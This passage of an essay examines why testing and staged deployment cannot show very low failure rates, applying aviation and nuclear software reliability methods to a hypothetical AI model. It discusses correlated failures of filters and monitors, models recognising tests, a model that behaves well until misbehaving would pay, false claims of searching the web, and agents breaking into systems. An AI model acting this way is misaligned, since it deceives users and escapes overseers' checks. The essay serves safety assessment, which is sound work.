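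This confidence also runs out sooner when use is growing. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a clean record supports five times as much further use. One clean year therefore supports five more years if the number of vehicles is fixed, but only about 17 more months if the maker adds vehicles at a constant rate from the start.

Evidence that a fault is absent could come from a mathematical proof, a very simple design, or a physical barrier such as a missing network connection. Bishop and colleagues thought it plausible to be confident that a simple safety monitor on a vehicle in a mine had no faults, but not the complex machine learning in an ordinary self-driving car. Language models are even further from that standard. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five fairly small published models.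 Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the questions when it produced only its most likely reply, but to 74 percent at least once in 10,000 tries. It is unreasonable to start out believing that such a model never gives harmful answers. It is more reasonable to believe that a weak model can't design a new pathogen, but that belief rests on tests of its ability and very little on how long it has gone without incident since its release.

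### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers faced this problem when software began to control flight. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy that just met this limit would run for more than a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would come after an average of 114 years.

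Repairing faults as they appear doesn't close the gap, because common faults appear early and rare ones remain. Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, took failure data from six small programs and extended the trend to the required level. For one program, engineers would have had to remove 23 faults, and the last would have taken about 340,000 years of running to appear. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

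How much redundancy improves safety depends on whether the redundant programs fail independently. If three separately written programs vote on each action, two of them must fail together to cause an accident. If their failures are independent, the chance of this is the product of two small probabilities, which is tiny. Butler and Finelli imagined programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and whose failures coincide once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test them for 100 years and probably never see a coincidence. They might then conclude that the programs were independent, and overestimate the system's safety several hundredfold. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program, failures coincided far more often than they would have if they were independent.

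AI companies make a similar calculation when they multiply the chance that an attack gets past a filter by the chance that it gets past a monitor. An unusual attack may get past both for the same reason.

The companies can at least run a million test conversations in far less time than an aircraft maker needs for a million flights. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that cheaper computing had made very long tests possible, but said the doubt was now about whether the test set-up and the method of judging the results could be trusted. If an automatic grader overlooks half of Juniper's failures, the limit after n clean sessions doubles to 6/n. If it overlooks every failure of a certain kind, no number of clean sessions can set a limit on how often that kind occurs.

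### How aviation fills the gap

Under American and European rules, a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. For design faults in software, Western regulators ask makers for evidence of good engineering practice, not a statistical demonstration that they meet this requirement. The standard for that evidence sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for software in a much less critical class.

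*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes a reason this might work. Meeting the objectives gives regulators confidence that the software has no serious fault. If they are 99 percent sure of that, the chance of a clean record is at least 99 percent for any number of flights, because software without a fault doesn't fail. About 1,000 test flights then give some protection in case the software is faulty. That is far too few to cover the life of a fleet, but it may be enough for the first six months with a handful of aircraft. Experience from those months is then evidence for the next six with a larger fleet, and so on.

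This is staged release with a strong prior. Rushby and colleagues offered it as a theory and suggested asking certifiers how often they expect software that meets the objectives to fail. The prior is also the weak point, since Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence in 2011 that the recommended practices achieve very low failure rates. The practices mainly help programmers write software that does what its designers specified, which is less useful when the specification is wrong. For example, MCAS, the software behind the two 737 MAX crashes, worked as its designers had intended.

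In the early 1990s, British guidance for nuclear plants never let assessors assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so operators had to add separate protection wherever they needed a lower failure rate. AI developers can copy this approach more easily than aviation's design rules, because they can add barriers around a model without knowing how to specify its behaviour.

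### Assumptions that fail for AI

The rule of three applies to independent trials, and a company can have far more sessions than independent trials. Suppose Juniper's 10,000 clean sessions came from 200 firms that each ran one routine task 50 times. If a given task either always triggers the fault or never does, the record contains only 200 independent trials, and the limit rises from 0.03 percent to 1.5 percent. Sessions also stop being independent once attackers share a method that works.

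The formulas also assume that the system stays the same, but AI companies replace their models every few months. Bishop and colleagues would let a maker carry evidence over to a new version if it showed convincingly that the change had not reduced safety. Even then, old evidence has limited value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that has completed 200 clean runs in a new setting. Adding 1,000 clean runs from an earlier setting raises confidence from 84 to about 90 percent, and further runs from the earlier setting add very little. The new setting in that example had fewer adverse situations than the old one, whereas AI companies usually move to settings with more, from vetted customers to the public.

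OpenAI has tested how well past use predicts a new model's behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They compared the resulting forecasts with what happened after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. This happened in 35 of every 100,000 replies, 21 times as often as forecast.

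These are good results for common faults. Most of the largest errors came from flaws in the simulation, which OpenAI can fix, and fewer from changes in what people asked. But for GPT-5.4, the method worked about as well overall as assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as its predecessor. Rates of misbehaviour also often varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues cautioned that the results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

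The study also measured how easily a model can recognise a test. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, and the model labelled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the sessions in each set of traditional tests, against 5.4 percent of real conversations. Replayed real conversations were much harder to distinguish from new ones, so using them as tests reduces the problem of evaluation awareness.

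Realism helps less with a model that behaves well only because misbehaving wouldn't yet gain it anything. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that Juniper is such a model. It would produce a million clean low-stakes sessions either way, so the chance afterwards is still 5 percent. Nobody knows how likely such a model is, and a longer record of low-stakes use can't settle the question.

### Harms that staging catches and misses

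Suppose a company gives Juniper to a small group, who use it for 100,000 sessions over a month. What the company learns depends mostly on the type of harm.

| Type of harm | Example | Chance that the stage reveals it | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, visible and repairable | False claims to have searched the web, in 35 of 100,000 sessions | Almost certain, if someone checks | Retrain the model or withdraw it |
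| Rare | A catastrophic failure once in 10 million sessions | 1% | Nothing specific, because it doesn't know of the fault |
| Delayed | Flaws in code that attackers discover a year later | Close to zero | Warn customers and repair the code it can trace |
| Irreversible | A user learns a working method for making a weapon | Depends on how often it happens and who is watching | Cut off access, but not erase what the user has learned |

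Staging works very well for the faults in the first row, which include most of those that customers complain about. But a clean stage can be very weak evidence against the rare failure. If testers had put the chance that Juniper had this fault at 50 percent, a clean month would lower their estimate only to 49.7 percent. At 100 million sessions a day, the same fault would cause ten catastrophes daily.

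A stage can miss even common harm if the harm appears after the stage ends. Every customer in the trial might receive flawed code, and the company would still have a clean record if the month ended before the flaws showed. It could wait longer, but a year is a long time for a product it expects to replace within months. When harm is irreversible, a stage may reveal it without preventing it, so the company has to rely on keeping the first case small. The catastrophes that stage gates are meant to prevent tend to have at least two of these features, rarity and permanence.

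### Near misses as evidence

Defenders of staging can reasonably answer that disasters seldom come without warning. Airlines must report serious incidents as well as crashes, so that investigators can correct a fault before it kills anyone. Bishop and colleagues note that accident rates have fallen continuously over the decades these schemes have operated, though aircraft and training also improved in that time.

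A small stage can reveal much more if testers count near misses. Suppose Juniper attempts a forbidden break-in once in 10,000 sessions, and one attempt in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe. A stage of 100,000 sessions would almost certainly miss the catastrophe, which happens once in 10 million sessions, but it would produce about ten attempts, enough to warn testers. If testers saw no attempts, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 sessions for attempts and therefore 3 in 100 million for catastrophes. If they counted only catastrophes, they would need 100 million clean sessions to establish the same bound.

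AI researchers can look for warnings even when a model's answers were harmless. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each request was to produce a dangerous answer, whether or not it had done so. A request with a 1 percent chance of getting past the model's refusals is a kind of near miss. The team found that the highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows, so researchers can use a few hundred requests to estimate the highest probability among many thousands. Forecasts for 90,000 requests based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 percent of the misuse cases. Angell and colleagues deliberately made a copy of the model less safe, sampled its harmful answers and corrected for the change. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

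The reply therefore refutes the claim that a company can learn nothing about a rare failure until it happens, but a factor of ten is still a wide margin when the harm is catastrophic. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later requests would resemble earlier ones and that attackers would not adapt. They tested expansions of up to a thousandfold, whereas going from 10,000 sessions to 100 million a day is a ten-thousandfold expansion on the first day alone.

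A more basic weakness of the near-miss calculation is its assumption of one catastrophe per 1,000 attempts. Airlines can estimate such ratios from decades of crashes and incidents. AI companies have had no catastrophes to count, and the ratio may change with each model, because a more capable model succeeds in more of its attempts. Littlewood and Strigini gave a related reason for caution about all software. An engineer can overload a bridge to measure its spare strength, but software tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than weaken gradually under a measurable stress.

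People also have to act on the warnings. OpenAI had at least two warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident is evidence that near misses do occur before serious failures in AI, and that they don't help prevent those failures unless someone has decided in advance how many are too many.

A repair after a near miss may not make the system safer. Bishop and colleagues warned that with machine learning, repeated repairs might just move the failure rate up and down. Training could also remove the warning signs but leave the underlying fault, especially if the signs come from the model's written reasoning. A company that retrains Juniper after a break-in attempt should therefore restart its count of clean sessions, unless it has separate evidence that the repair worked and did no other damage.
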